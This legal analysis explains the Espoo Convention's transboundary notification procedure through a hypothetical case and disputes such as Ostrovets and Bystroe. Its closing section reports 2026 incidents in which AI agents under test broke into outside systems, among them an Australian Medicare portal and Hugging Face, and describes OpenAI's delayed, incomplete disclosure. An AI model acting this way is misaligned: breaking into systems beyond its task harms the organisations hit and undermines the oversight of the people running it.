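Article 3 requires the state of origin to notify the affected state as early as possible, and no later than it informs its own public. The notification includes a description of the project, any available information about its effects abroad, the kind of decision pending, and a reasonable deadline for a reply.

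Notification therefore comes earlier than in the sequence the International Court of Justice set out in 2015. The affected state hears about the project before the assessment is complete, and ideally before it starts, so it can influence what the assessment covers.

The deadline for notifying an affected state depends on when a government informs its own public about a project, and some governments do that quite late. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*, the European Community declared on ratifying the Convention that if the public is first informed when the assessment file is ready, the affected state need not be notified any earlier. A neighbour notified at that point would have little say over the file's contents. The Meeting of the Parties has recommended notifying affected states during scoping, when officials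 decide what the file should cover.

On 1 March 2027 Orland announces the project at home and emails a notification to Averia's environment ministry. It attaches a short description of the plant, a map and the early modelling, explains that the pending decision is whether to grant a construction permit, and asks for a reply by 30 April. The Meeting of the Parties to the Espoo Convention decided in 2014 that notification by email is acceptable. It also decided that a lack of diplomatic relations does not excuse a government from applying the Convention, and that governments are answerable for the mistakes of any intermediary they use to deliver a notification.

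Averia now chooses whether to take part. If it declines or misses the deadline, the later steps no longer apply, and Orland can follow its domestic law. People in Averia would then lose most of their rights under the Convention because their government declined or failed to reply in time.

Averia replies on 20 April that it will take part. It does not have to say whether it supports the plant. It asks Orland to study the salmon and to consider dry cooling, which uses air instead of river water. An amendment to the convention supports this kind of request, because it says the affected state should, where appropriate, have an opportunity to take part in scoping. The amendment took effect in October 2017, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendments to the Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*. In May, Orland sends a timetable and more detail about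 the plant, and asks for fish counts and air-quality readings from Averia's side of the border. Averia must promptly supply any such data that it can reasonably obtain and that Orland needs for the assessment.

### The assessment file and the public

Article 4 requires the state of origin to give the affected state the assessment file. Appendix II sets out its minimum contents:

- the project and its purpose;
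- reasonable alternatives where appropriate, such as another site or technology, and the option of not building;
- the surroundings that the project or its alternatives would significantly affect;
- the expected effects, with an estimate of how significant they are;
- measures to keep the harm to a minimum;
- the forecasting methods, assumptions and data behind the findings;
- gaps in knowledge and uncertainties;
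- plans for monitoring, where appropriate;
- a summary for readers without technical training.

The Convention does not specify who writes the assessment file. Developers usually commission it from consultants, so the company seeking the permit helps produce the main evidence about the harm. The file must disclose its methods and gaps, which partly compensates for this by letting the affected state's experts check the forecasts themselves.

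The section on alternatives can cause the most trouble for a government that has already decided. Under the 2014 decision, the choice of location should result from the assessment, and officials should not settle it before the final report. The exception is a site chosen through an earlier assessment of a wider plan, provided that the affected state also took part in that assessment.

Orland's ministry sends Averia the 600-page file on 1 March 2028. Orland has translated the summary and the chapters on air and the river. The Convention has no rule about translation, so states can disagree about who pays and how much to translate. The Meeting of the Parties has said that a website can help the public take part if both states agree to use one, the information is complete and timely, and the relevant parts are in the affected state's language.

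People in the affected area can comment, and so can their government. Article 2 requires the state of origin to give them an opportunity equivalent to its own public's, and both states must arrange for them to see the file. Averia puts the documents online and in local libraries. On 12 April 2028 it holds a hearing in a border town, where officials from Orland answer questions. The Meeting of the Parties considers hearings an essential step, though the Convention does not mention them. By the closing date of 15 May, Orland's ministry has received 340 comments, most about fishing.

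### Consultation and the final decision

Once the environmental impact assessment documentation is complete, Article 5 requires the two governments to begin consultations "without undue delay" on the likely impact abroad and ways to reduce or eliminate it. They may also discuss alternatives, including not building at all, and monitoring paid for by the state of origin. The Meeting of the Parties has warned against treating consultation as "a mere formality", and expects the state of origin to meet any reasonable request from the affected state about the scope of the information.

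The Convention sets no minimum or maximum length for the talks and leaves the two governments to agree on a reasonable period at the start. Orland and Averia agree on three months from 5 June 2028. Averia asks Orland to move the plant or use dry cooling. Orland rejects both because of the cost, but it offers to limit the temperature of the discharged water and pays for a monitoring station at the border. Averia still objects to the plant when the talks end on 5 September.

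Orland makes the final decision alone, but Article 6 requires it to take "due account" of the assessment, the public's comments and the outcome of the consultations. The Convention does not define "due account", and Orland can read Averia's objections carefully and still reject them. It must also send Averia the decision and the reasons for it. The reasons matter because outsiders can check them. If Orland's permit did not mention the salmon or the 340 comments, Averia could argue that Orland had ignored them. If Orland explained in the permit why dry cooling cost too much, Averia would find the decision much harder to challenge under Article 6, even if its engineers thought the reasoning was poor.

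Orland grants the permit on 20 November 2028 and sends Averia a copy with its reasons. In February 2029, before construction begins, biologists in Averia find a salmon spawning ground just below the border. Article 6 also requires either state to tell the other immediately if, before work starts, it learns of new information that could have materially affected the decision. Averia must therefore tell Orland about the spawning ground, and it can ask for consultations on whether to revise the decision. After a month of talks, Orland keeps the permit but lowers the temperature limit.

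The last step, a post-project analysis under Article 7, is optional. Either government can request one, and the two then decide whether to do it and how extensive it should be. The analysis involves monitoring the finished project, and can include checking whether the operator is complying with the permit and whether the forecasts were right. Orland and Averia agree to monitor the river for five years from the plant's opening in 2032. In August 2033 the border station records higher temperatures than those predicted in the file. If either government finds signs of significant harm, it must inform the other immediately. The two must then consult on measures to reduce or eliminate the harm, though Averia still cannot order the plant to close.

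Leaving the Convention does not release a government from a procedure already under way, because Articles 3 to 6 still apply to any project it has already notified. But Article 2(8) preserves national laws that protect commercial secrets and information that would harm national security if disclosed. It lacks the good-faith condition that the International Law Commission attached to its own secrecy exception. The wording concerns the supply of information and does not clearly exempt whole projects. In June 2026, however, the EU and its member states argued that Article 2(8) covers projects to secure the EU's external borders, as the Council of the European Union's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2026) records.

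### The inquiry commission

Suppose instead that Orland concludes the plant cannot harm Averia and sends nothing, and Averia learns about the plant from a newspaper. Under Article 3(7), a state that thinks a listed project will affect it can require the state of origin to exchange enough information for a discussion. If the two agree that significant harm is likely, the normal procedure applies. If they disagree, either can put the question to an inquiry commission, unless they agree on another way to settle it.

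Under Appendix IV, the commission has three members. Each government appoints a scientific or technical expert, and those two choose a president who has no ties to either country and has not dealt with the matter before. The commission reaches its opinion by majority, using accepted scientific principles, and includes any dissent. The opinion is due within two months after the commission is established, or four if it needs more time. The two governments normally split the cost equally.

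An unwilling state can slow this procedure down but cannot block it. If Orland refuses to appoint an expert, UNECE's Executive Secretary can eventually appoint one, and the commission can finish its work without Orland's participation. The time limits for appointments would let Orland use up about six months by refusing. The procedure does not suspend construction in the meantime.

The commission considers only whether significant harm is likely. Under the Convention, its role is to "advise", and its opinion is not expressly binding, though a government that still refused to notify after a finding against it would struggle to defend itself in the compliance procedure. Averia also has to learn about the plant before it can make a request under Article 3(7). Under the 2014 decision, the possibility of such a request does not relieve Orland of its own duty to notify.

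### The Implementation Committee

The Implementation Committee reviews whether parties are following the Convention. Under rules that the Meeting of the Parties adopted in 2014, the Meeting elects eight parties to the Committee, and each appoints a member. The members therefore come from governments, unlike the independent experts of an inquiry commission. A member whose own state has made a complaint, or is the subject of one, must stay out of the case.

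A case can begin in three ways:

- A party complains about another party.
- A party reports its own difficulties in complying.
- The Committee opens a case on its own initiative, for example after receiving information from the public.

Campaigners and residents can send the Committee information, but they cannot force it to open a case. When one government complains about another, both can present their views, and the Committee normally discusses the matter in private. It sends both governments its draft findings and considers their responses before adopting the findings by consensus.

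The Committee can find that a state has broken particular articles and recommend next steps. It can also offer help, such as the advice on procedural, technical or administrative matters described in a draft of the rules (UNECE, 2004). If a state persistently fails to comply, the Committee's strongest option is to recommend that the Meeting suspend the state's special rights and privileges under the Convention, including the right to appoint a Committee member. The Committee cannot cancel a permit, halt construction or award compensation.

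The findings then go to the Meeting of the Parties. In 2014 the Meeting endorsed the Committee's findings, asked governments to change their laws or resume consultations, and required some of them to report every year. It also kept in force a caution it had previously issued to Ukraine. The Meeting now works in three-year cycles, so construction may continue for a long time before the Meeting endorses a finding.

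The Convention describes this procedure as "non-adversarial and assistance-oriented". A state that wants a binding judgment has to seek it elsewhere. Unlike under the Early Notification Convention, states have to opt in to compulsory dispute settlement, and a case can go ahead only between states that have accepted the same obligation. The Dutch Treaty Database records opt-in declarations from only Austria, Bulgaria, Liechtenstein and the Netherlands.

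### Plans, programmes and the wider world

By the time a company applies to build a gas power station, the government may already have decided how much gas power it wants and where to put it. The Convention requires parties only to "endeavour" to apply the principles of assessment to policies, plans and programmes. The Protocol on Strategic Environmental Assessment, adopted in Kyiv on 21 May 2003, requires governments to assess certain plans and programmes, and to notify and consult a neighbour when carrying them out is likely to have significant effects across the border. Its requirements for policies and legislation are weaker.

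If Orland had chosen the river site in a national energy plan, the Protocol could have given Averia a chance to object before anyone had designed the plant. Under the 2014 decision, Orland could have treated the site as settled when it later assessed the plant. The Protocol is a separate treaty, so joining the Convention does not bind a state to it. The Implementation Committee reviews compliance with both.

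The parties to the Convention are 44 states and the European Union. Malta was the last to join, in 2010. The United States, Russia and Iceland signed in 1991 but have not ratified, so the procedure does not bind them. Canada is a party, but it excluded projects outside the federal government's powers over environmental assessment. Eight European governments objected that this left unclear how far Canada was bound, and Canada replied that it would accept the Convention only on those terms.

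States outside the UNECE region, such as China, cannot yet join the Espoo Convention. An amendment adopted in 2001 would let any UN member join with the approval of the Meeting of the Parties. In August 2014 it took effect among the states that had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*. But the Meeting cannot consider an application until the amendment is in force for every state and organisation that was a party on 27 February 2001. Of these, only the United Kingdom and Armenia had yet to ratify it in June 2026. The EU and its member states urged both to do so before the next Meeting, which is due to open in Geneva on 1 December 2026.

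## What Espoo consultation has achieved in disputed cases

In the Orland example, the government notified its neighbour early and answered its objections. The best-known disputes before the Implementation Committee began when a government notified the states concerned late, notified only some of them, or notified none.

### The Ostrovets nuclear plant

Belarus built its first nuclear power plant at Ostrovets, about 20 kilometres from the Lithuanian border and an estimated 40 to 50 kilometres from Vilnius, Lithuania's capital. The plant has two Russian reactors with a combined output of 2,400 megawatts. *The EIA Process of the Belarus Nuclear Power Plant* (2014), a fact sheet that presents Lithuania's case, dates the first work on the site to 2008, a year before Belarus notified the states that might suffer harm. Construction stayed ahead of the Espoo procedure after that.

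| Date | Espoo procedure | The plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | Lithuania begins raising questions | Preparatory work starts on the site |
| August 2009 | Belarus sends its notification | |
| June 2011 | Lithuania complains to the Committee | |
| July 2012 | | Belarus and Russia sign the construction contract |
| April 2013 | The Committee finds several breaches | |
| October 2013 to February 2014 | | Belarus authorises construction of both reactors |
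| June 2014 | The Meeting of the Parties endorses the findings | The first reactor is about 10% built |
| June 2017 | The Meeting closes without a decision | |
| February 2019 | The Meeting finds the choice of site poorly justified | |
| November 2020 | | The first reactor joins the grid |
| December 2020 | The Meeting reaffirms the breaches | |
| June 2021 | | The first reactor enters regular operation |
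| December 2023 | The Meeting reaffirms the breaches again | |

In April 2013 the Committee accepted that Belarus had a legal procedure for assessing projects, and that its notification had described the project and allowed a reasonable time for a reply. But it found that Belarus had breached the rules on public participation, the assessment file, consultation and the final decision. Belarus had also chosen the site before informing Lithuania, according to the Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *The Espoo Convention's Implementation Committee finds that Belarus breached the international convention*. This mattered because Lithuania's main objection was to the site. Once a government has chosen a site, consultation can still improve the cooling system or the emergency plans, but it is unlikely to get the reactors moved further from Vilnius.

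The Committee asked Belarus to answer Lithuania's questions in detail and give the Lithuanian public a chance to comment. In June 2013 Belarus sent a file of about 1,000 pages. Lithuanian experts concluded that it was the 2010 version, with nothing added in response to the findings. Software apparently produced the Lithuanian translation, which rendered the "plant" in "nuclear power plant" as vegetation and in places replaced Lithuania with Uzbekistan.

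Belarus wanted to discuss the file with the Lithuanian public two weeks later. Lithuania asked for more time and a hearing in Vilnius, but Belarus held the event in Ostrovets on 17 August, so Lithuanians needed a visa to attend. According to press reports cited in the fact sheet, about 200 people came, most of them from the town beside Ignalina, Lithuania's closed nuclear plant. *Lithuania indignant over neighbouring Belarus’ nuclear project safety claims* (Ozharovsky, 2010) describes an earlier public hearing in Vilnius, on 2 March 2010, where participants strongly opposed the plant. Lithuania's complaint is therefore better understood as one about the quality of the consultation than about its complete absence.

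In June 2014 the Meeting of the Parties endorsed the findings and asked Belarus to continue the procedure. The two governments could still discuss safety measures, but Belarus had already made its final decision on 2 November 2013. The first reactor was about a tenth complete by early July 2014, as Mitev (2014) reports in *Belarus Nuclear Plant In Non-Compliance With Espoo Convention*. Days after the Meeting, a Belarusian deputy minister said there were no discrepancies between the plant's assessment and the Convention, according to BelTA's *BelNPP EIA procedures in compliance with Espoo Convention* (2014). Her claim went far beyond the findings of the Committee, which had accepted the country's legislation but not its handling of Ostrovets.

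The next Meeting, in Minsk in June 2017, ended without a compliance decision on any country. Seman (2017), in *Nuclear accountability curbed by EU politics and industry interests*, blamed the European Union, which she said was under pressure from members with nuclear industries. She worked for Bankwatch, a campaigning network that wanted stricter findings. The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Ostrovets in the focus of the Meeting of the Espoo Convention Parties* pointed out that the 2014 decision remained valid, but Lithuania had to wait until February 2019 for a new one.

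The 2019 decision finally addressed the choice of site. A Lithuanian note in the Council of the European Union's *Intermediary Sessions of the Meetings of the Parties to the Convention* (2018) quotes the Committee's draft, which concluded that the file did not contain enough information to justify choosing Ostrovets and that Belarus had therefore breached Articles 4, 5 and 6. The Parties approved this conclusion, as Charter 97's *Belarus Recognized As Offender Of ESPOO Convention When Constructing NPP* (2019) reported. They did not find that Ostrovets was unsafe or that another site would have been better.

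### Belarus's defence

The Belarusian Foreign Ministry (2019) rejected the decision the same day. It argued that the Convention contains no criterion of "sufficient" information and that the Committee had never explained what was missing. The complaint about vagueness is fair, since Appendix II requires a description of reasonable alternatives only "where appropriate" and does not specify how much detail is enough. But if a government could satisfy this requirement by merely naming other sites, the affected state could not check why the government had rejected them.

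The ministry also said that Belarus had been unable to comment officially on the claims. If so, the Committee departed from its normal practice of sending draft findings to the governments concerned. That would be a serious fault, because the procedure allows no appeal.

Its accusation of bloc voting is harder to assess. In early 2019, 28 of the 44 states in the Convention were EU members, enough to outvote the rest. In September 2023, seven of the eight members at the Committee's session came from EU countries. However, the bloc had not always helped Lithuania. In 2014 the EU proposed that the Meeting welcome the steps both governments had taken since the findings, and according to Seman, the EU prevented a decision in Minsk.

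Belarus said, correctly, that the Convention does not regulate nuclear safety and that a state is entitled to a peaceful nuclear programme, but the finding against it was that it had followed the procedure badly. Belarus also said that it had repeatedly offered talks, and even a jointly built plant, and that Lithuania had avoided both. Lithuania's position suggests that better consultation might not have ended the dispute. Lithuania calls the existing plant an "unacceptable risk" in the Council of the European Union's *Environmental and safety implications of the Belarusian Nuclear Power Plant in Ostrovets* (2026), and wants operation suspended until independent experts have verified that Belarus has dealt with the outstanding safety issues.

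The Parties repeated their finding in December 2020, the month after the first reactor joined the grid, though the IAEA (2022) dates the reactor's operation from June 2021. In December 2023 the Parties unanimously reaffirmed the breaches and noted that Belarus had made too little progress, according to the Lithuanian Environment Ministry's *Parties to the Espoo Convention have unanimously reaffirmed Belarus's violations* (2023). They also found that Belarus's national law did not comply with the Convention, although the Committee had accepted the legal framework ten years earlier.

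### The Bystroe Canal and the inquiry commission

Ukraine's Bystroe Canal gives ships a deep-water route through the Danube delta to the Black Sea. Romania, which shares the delta, feared damage to its wildlife. Ukraine described the work as restoring an old waterway and at first did not think it was likely to cause significant harm across the border. It approved the first phase in April 2004 and began work in May.

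Romania complained to the Implementation Committee later that month and in August requested an inquiry commission of independent experts. The inquiry request blocked the complaint, because the Committee could not consider a complaint while an inquiry was under way. UNECE's *Report of the Meeting of the Parties to the Convention* (2008) records that the experts gave their opinion on 10 July 2006, almost two years after the request. They unanimously found that the canal was likely to cause significant harm in Romania.

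Romania then sent five notes asking to take part in the assessment, and in January 2007 it complained to the Committee again. It received a notification on 24 April 2007, more than nine months after the experts had reported. Eight days later, Ukraine celebrated the official opening of the canal, and at the end of May it told UNECE it was still studying the issues the experts had raised.

The Committee also had trouble establishing what Ukraine had decided. In June 2007 the Ukrainian delegation said the final decision on the second phase was a local construction permit, which nobody had yet issued. The Committee relied on this when it completed its findings on 17 January 2008. Three weeks later it had to revise those findings, after learning that the Ukrainian government had approved the whole project on 28 December. Its report suggests that this was partly due to confusion, since Ukraine's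 rules did not make clear which of several permits was the final one, and the government's own documents gave conflicting dates.

The Committee's findings strengthened the inquiry procedure by holding that the state of origin cannot challenge the experts' opinion and must notify immediately if they find that significant harm is likely. This gives the opinion more force than the word "advise" in Article 3(7) suggests. But the opinion does not apply retroactively, and the Committee found no clear rule requiring a government to stop building when another state requests an inquiry. It argued that Ukraine should have stopped anyway, because continuing defeated the purpose of asking the experts. A government that wants to build quickly could ignore that argument, and Ukraine had largely finished the first phase of the canal by the time the experts reported.

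In May 2008 the Meeting of the Parties declared Ukraine in non-compliance and decided to issue a formal caution that October unless Ukraine stopped the work, repealed its decision and took steps to comply. Ukraine promised at the Meeting to repeal the decision, but the caution was still in force in 2014. Ukraine and Romania signed a bilateral agreement on assessments in November 2022. The following May, Ukraine sent Romania the file for a new reconstruction project on the canal, and Romania consulted its public about it. UNECE's *Report of the Implementation Committee on its fifty-seventh session* (2023) acknowledges these steps and the difficulties of wartime, but 19 years after Romania's first complaint, the Committee still found Ukraine in breach.

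### Rivne and the lifetime-extension guidance

Two reactors at Ukraine's Rivne nuclear plant reached the end of their 30-year design lives in December 2010 and December 2011. Ukraine extended their operation by 20 years without a transboundary assessment. It was unclear whether the extension counted as a "proposed activity" under the Convention, because Ukraine was not building anything new, but the Implementation Committee decided that it did.

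Campaigners disagree about whether the Meeting of the Parties endorsed this finding in June 2014. Seman wrote that the Parties refused and limited their text to Rivne. The Ecologist's *Europe's ageing nuclear reactors will have to undergo environmental assessments* reported that they endorsed it, and concluded that all of Europe's ageing reactors would now need an assessment.

The EU's proposed amendments explain much of the disagreement. The draft decision left open whether the Meeting would endorse the Rivne findings or merely take note of them. In the Council of the European Union's *ESPOO Convention* (2014), the EU chose "endorses" for all three findings: that the extension was a proposed activity, that Ukraine's legal framework was inadequate, and that Ukraine had breached the Convention at Rivne. But it wanted the draft's reference to extending the life of "a" nuclear plant to cover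 only the plant in the proceedings. It also proposed deleting several follow-up paragraphs and asking the Committee to take Ukraine's good faith into account.

The Meeting endorsed the findings, but the wording on extensions applied only to Rivne. Seman was wrong about the endorsement but right that the wording had been narrowed, and The Ecologist mistook a decision on one plant for a general rule. The EU had reason to be cautious because some of its members had old reactors. Seman counted 93 ageing units across Europe whose operators were seeking extensions over the next decade.

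Ukraine eventually carried out the assessment. It notified seven states in January 2018 and sent them its report in June 2019, according to the *Environmental Impact Assessment of the Proposed activity* (2024) by Ukraine's Ministry of Environmental Protection and Natural Resources. Moldova declined to take part. Slovakia, Hungary and Romania had finished their consultations by September 2021, while Poland asked for more documents and finished in March 2024. Talks with Belarus stopped after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, which Belarus assisted.

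Austria also took part, although it has no border with Ukraine, and commissioned its own expert review, Becker, Decker and Mraz's *Rivne 1&2 Lifetime Extension Environmental Impact Assessment* (2021). In August 2023 Austria told Ukraine that the consultations were incomplete because it had not received a final decision. Ukraine answered Austria's outstanding questions in October and, when Austria did not reply, concluded that it had no more. Ukraine published the result in November 2024, almost 14 years after the first reactor's design life had ended. The seven governments had a chance to question Ukraine's safety case, but the reactors had been running throughout.

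In December 2020, the Parties adopted guidance on applying the Convention to lifetime extensions, according to the Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Parties to the Espoo Convention reaffirmed that Belarus had failed to comply*. The Committee has since used it to review the Borssele nuclear plant in the Netherlands. It concluded that changes to Dutch nuclear law and the plant's licence between 2010 and 2013 together amounted to a lifetime extension until 2033. The Netherlands had notified Flanders, the neighbouring Belgian region, but not the national authorities of Belgium or Germany. The Committee nevertheless closed the case in 2023. Germany had known about the plan since 2012 but had not asked for discussions under the Convention, and Flanders had shown no interest in joining the assessment.

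For a further extension beyond 2033, the Netherlands consulted ten potentially affected parties on the scope of the assessment before changing its law. This consultation came much earlier in the process and reached more parties than its notification a decade before. The guidance and the Committee's inquiry gave Dutch officials a strong reason to consult this way, though they may have had others. The Committee also examined other plants despite the narrow wording of 2014, and in the same session it considered whether to open a case about Tricastin 1, one of 32 French reactors due for extension.

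### Hinkley Point C and unlikely accidents

In 2013 the United Kingdom gave planning consent for Hinkley Point C, a nuclear plant with two reactors on the coast of south-west England, without first notifying other states. In normal operation the reactors would have little effect abroad, and the government considered an accident bad enough to harm another country too unlikely to take into account. The Court of Appeal in London accepted this approach in 2014, when it rejected a challenge by An Taisce, an Irish conservation charity. But the Implementation Committee found that the United Kingdom should have notified the states that might be affected, because significant harm to them from a major accident could not be ruled out.

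The disagreement was about the word "likely" in the Convention, since neither side thought a severe accident probable. The British approach is closer to the word's ordinary meaning. The Committee's approach takes account of both the probability of an accident and the harm it would do, so it fits better with the customary standard of due diligence, under which a state must take more care as the possible harm grows.

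A practical objection to the Committee's approach is that it sets no obvious limit on which states must be notified. Fallout from Chernobyl reached Sweden, so on this test a government planning a reactor might have to notify most of Europe, and translate and answer comments from countries that face almost no danger. The Rivne case suggests that the burden is tolerable. Ukraine notified seven states, Moldova withdrew with a single letter, and the states that cared most about the plant asked most of the questions. But replies took years, and that delay would be a much bigger problem for a developer waiting for a construction permit than for the operator of reactors already running.

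The Parties to the Espoo Convention had the Hinkley finding on their agenda in Minsk in 2017 but postponed it along with the other findings. The postponed cases were back on their agenda in February 2019, and construction of the plant continued.

### Routine consultation

Cases reach the Committee because something has gone wrong, so they are a poor sample of how governments usually behave. Judging by the Committee's case numbers, governments had made only nine complaints about each other by April 2023, almost 19 years after Romania made the first. Some governments that did not complain may have been satisfied, but others may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with a neighbour or a complaint in return. Belarus made the ninth complaint, against Poland, over a border barrier through the Białowieża forest. Poland replied that the Convention did not cover the barrier and that national security took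 precedence in any case.

UNECE's second official review of practice covers mid-2003 to the end of 2005 and draws on questionnaires from 33 of the 40 states then party to the Convention. It found that some governments seemed to apply the Convention routinely, while others in a similar position were reluctant to start consultations. Governments' complaints were mostly practical. Austria and Lithuania wanted bilateral agreements to settle deadlines and translation, and Hungary had found diplomatic channels so slow that direct contacts between officials were vital. Hungary also wanted more resources because its caseload was growing, which suggests that it used the Convention regularly.

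Lithuania followed ordinary practice in planning the decommissioning of Ignalina. In June 2023, it sent out a notification with an English summary of the assessment's proposed scope. It added a Polish translation for Poland, under an agreement between the two countries. Such notices seldom attract attention outside the ministries concerned.

It is much harder to tell how often consultation changes a project. Governments reported on their own conduct in the questionnaires, and few had checked a finished project against the forecasts. Some of the best results would also be hard to see. If a ministry moves a road away from a shared wetland during scoping, there may be no dispute and little record of the original plan. The evidence from routine cases therefore shows that governments use the procedure, but not how much it changes what they build. For projects that a government considers strategic,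 Ostrovets and Bystroe are probably a better guide than routine cases such as motorways and pig farms.

### Effects on disputed projects

Consultation did not move any of these disputed projects or prevent them from starting. Ostrovets opened on the site that Belarus had chosen, and the Rivne reactors never had to stop for their assessment. Work on the Bystroe Canal halted for 17 months from June 2005, while the inquiry was under way, but then resumed. The first Ostrovets reactor started about three years later than planned, but large nuclear projects often run late, and the Committee had no power to delay this one.

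Lithuania obtained more information about the Ostrovets nuclear plant. In December 2014, six months after the first decision against it, Belarus approved a programme for monitoring the plant's effects. According to the Belarusian NPP's *Radiation-and-Environmental Monitoring Report for 2022*, the programme's purpose is to comply with Article 7 of the Convention. Lithuania's environment ministry has published one of the plant's monitoring reports. The data come from the plant's operator and its contractors, so Lithuania still has to compare them with its own measurements.

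The independent checks were less satisfactory. The Meeting had encouraged Belarus in 2014 to invite an IAEA mission to review the site, and Belarus did so in 2017. According to Lithuania, Belarus limited the mission's scope to exclude earthquake risk, the suitability of the ground and the number of people living nearby. These were the subjects most relevant to the choice of site. Belarus also put the plant through the EU's "stress tests", a safety review introduced after Fukushima, but it had agreed to those separately. European regulators endorsed the resulting report in July 2018, and Lithuania says the report identified serious deficiencies in the design.

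Belarus has since followed at least the early steps of the procedure more closely. At the end of 2025 it notified Lithuania of a planned store for radioactive waste and named three possible locations. Lithuania replied with 27 comments on the scope of the assessment, while they could still influence the choice. But it also cited press reports from August 2025 that Belarus might already prefer the location nearest Vilnius and had begun related work at Ostrovets. Belarusian officials have also raised the possibility of a third reactor at the plant. Belarus would have to notify Lithuania of that too, but with two reactors already there, it would be difficult to argue for building anywhere else.

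## Who must be told today when an AI incident crosses a border

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent broke into an Australian government website during an internal test run by OpenAI, the US company that makes ChatGPT. An agent is a program built on an AI model that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. The Early Notification and Espoo conventions place their duties on governments, and are based on the assumption that the state of origin knows or can find out what happens at the plants it licenses. That assumption did not hold in this case, because the US government had licensed nothing and OpenAI itself did not notice the breach for almost eight weeks.

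### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model was experimental and ran without the full safeguards of the company's public products, according to the OpenAI statement relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and found that the server would run commands sent through the public interface without an account or password. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the government says the portal held none.

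Much of the chronology comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

- 18 June: The agent enters the portal. In Australia it is early on 19 June.
- 11 or 12 August: OpenAI identifies the breach while reviewing old test runs. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the earlier date, and the tabled documents place OpenAI's written record no later than 12 August.
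- 1 September: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, meets Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. OpenAI does not use the meeting to raise the breach, according to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, which relays reporting by the Guardian.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- 11 September: Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
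- 15 September: They confirm the vulnerability and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency.
- 19 September: The news reaches the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator.
- 24 September: Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach.

OpenAI therefore sent its email 84 days after the breach and about a month after discovering it. The Australian government then took nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office, so emailing the same inbox sooner would have removed only part of the delay.

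The email also described a "security vulnerability" and said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the company's later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have discovered this after sending the email, but an agency that believes its credentials are safe has less reason to replace them quickly. The Early Notification Convention addresses this problem by requiring updates.

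Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). He said staff had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the affected organisations (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also said they had seen the breach as a technical matter and so wanted to contact technical counterparts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

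Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would in future report early and with partial information. He pointed to a later breach in New South Wales, which the company had reported to the state government within 48 hours because it now monitored models in real time during tests. That report is better evidence of change than the apology, but it is only one case, and OpenAI made it while under intense scrutiny. By then the company had informed more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents in which its agents had acted in unintended ways.

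The public record shows no warning from the US government. Albanese said that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all" (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). This seems to rule out an earlier message from Washington, and the published timelines do not mention a later one. It is unclear whether any US official knew about the breach in August. OpenAI's email was not a notification in the international-law sense, because it came from a company, not a state.

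### Hugging Face, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI found the Australian breach only because it was investigating another one. Between 11 and 13 July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It then began searching its earlier tests for other victims and found the breach of the Medicare portal about three weeks later.

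Anthropic, a rival US developer, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Jose and Thomas note that Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their agents accessed outside systems. Anthropic told the Australian committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government site.

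In each case a company informed the victims, the public or both, at a time it chose. No government is known to have notified another as a result.

### Harm through "physical consequences"

The International Law Commission's 2001 Articles require immediate notification in an emergency, which would give an affected state the clearest claim to a warning. But Article 1 limits the Articles to activities that risk significant transboundary harm "through their physical consequences".

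The Commission's commentary explains that its members wanted to exclude harm from monetary, social and economic policy. If one country raises its interest rates and ruins exporters in another, the Articles do not apply. The commentary therefore requires that the activity itself have a physical quality and that the harm result from that quality. In its example, a stockpile of weapons falls within the Articles because it might blow up by accident, not because an army might use the weapons in a war.

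A lawyer for an affected state could argue that the Articles cover AI. A data centre is a physical installation, and its signals travel along cables. If an AI agent opens a sluice gate or cuts the power to a hospital abroad, people are hurt just as they would be by a burst dam. The Articles do not exclude software by name. The Commission did not attach a list of covered activities, partly because it expected new technology to make any list out of date.

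The reply is that AI, unlike a reactor, is dangerous because of the information it produces and the instructions it sends, not because of what it is made of. Every message has some physical form, even a false rumour that starts a run on a foreign bank. If electrical signals were enough to satisfy Article 1, the limit would exclude almost nothing, and the Commission plainly meant it to exclude something.

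When a criminal uses a model to attack a foreign power grid, the harm follows from a person's decision, much as it does when an army fires its weapons. An agent that attacks the grid during a test, without being asked to, is closer to the accidental explosion of a weapons stockpile. The Articles therefore apply most plausibly to AI accidents that cause physical damage, and much less plausibly to accidents that only expose or copy data.

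On either reading, the Medicare breach probably falls outside these duties. The agent damaged no equipment and hurt nobody, and viewing unpublished health statistics would be hard to count as "significant" harm. The best argument that the duties do apply is that the stolen credentials could have led to something worse.

### When only the company knows

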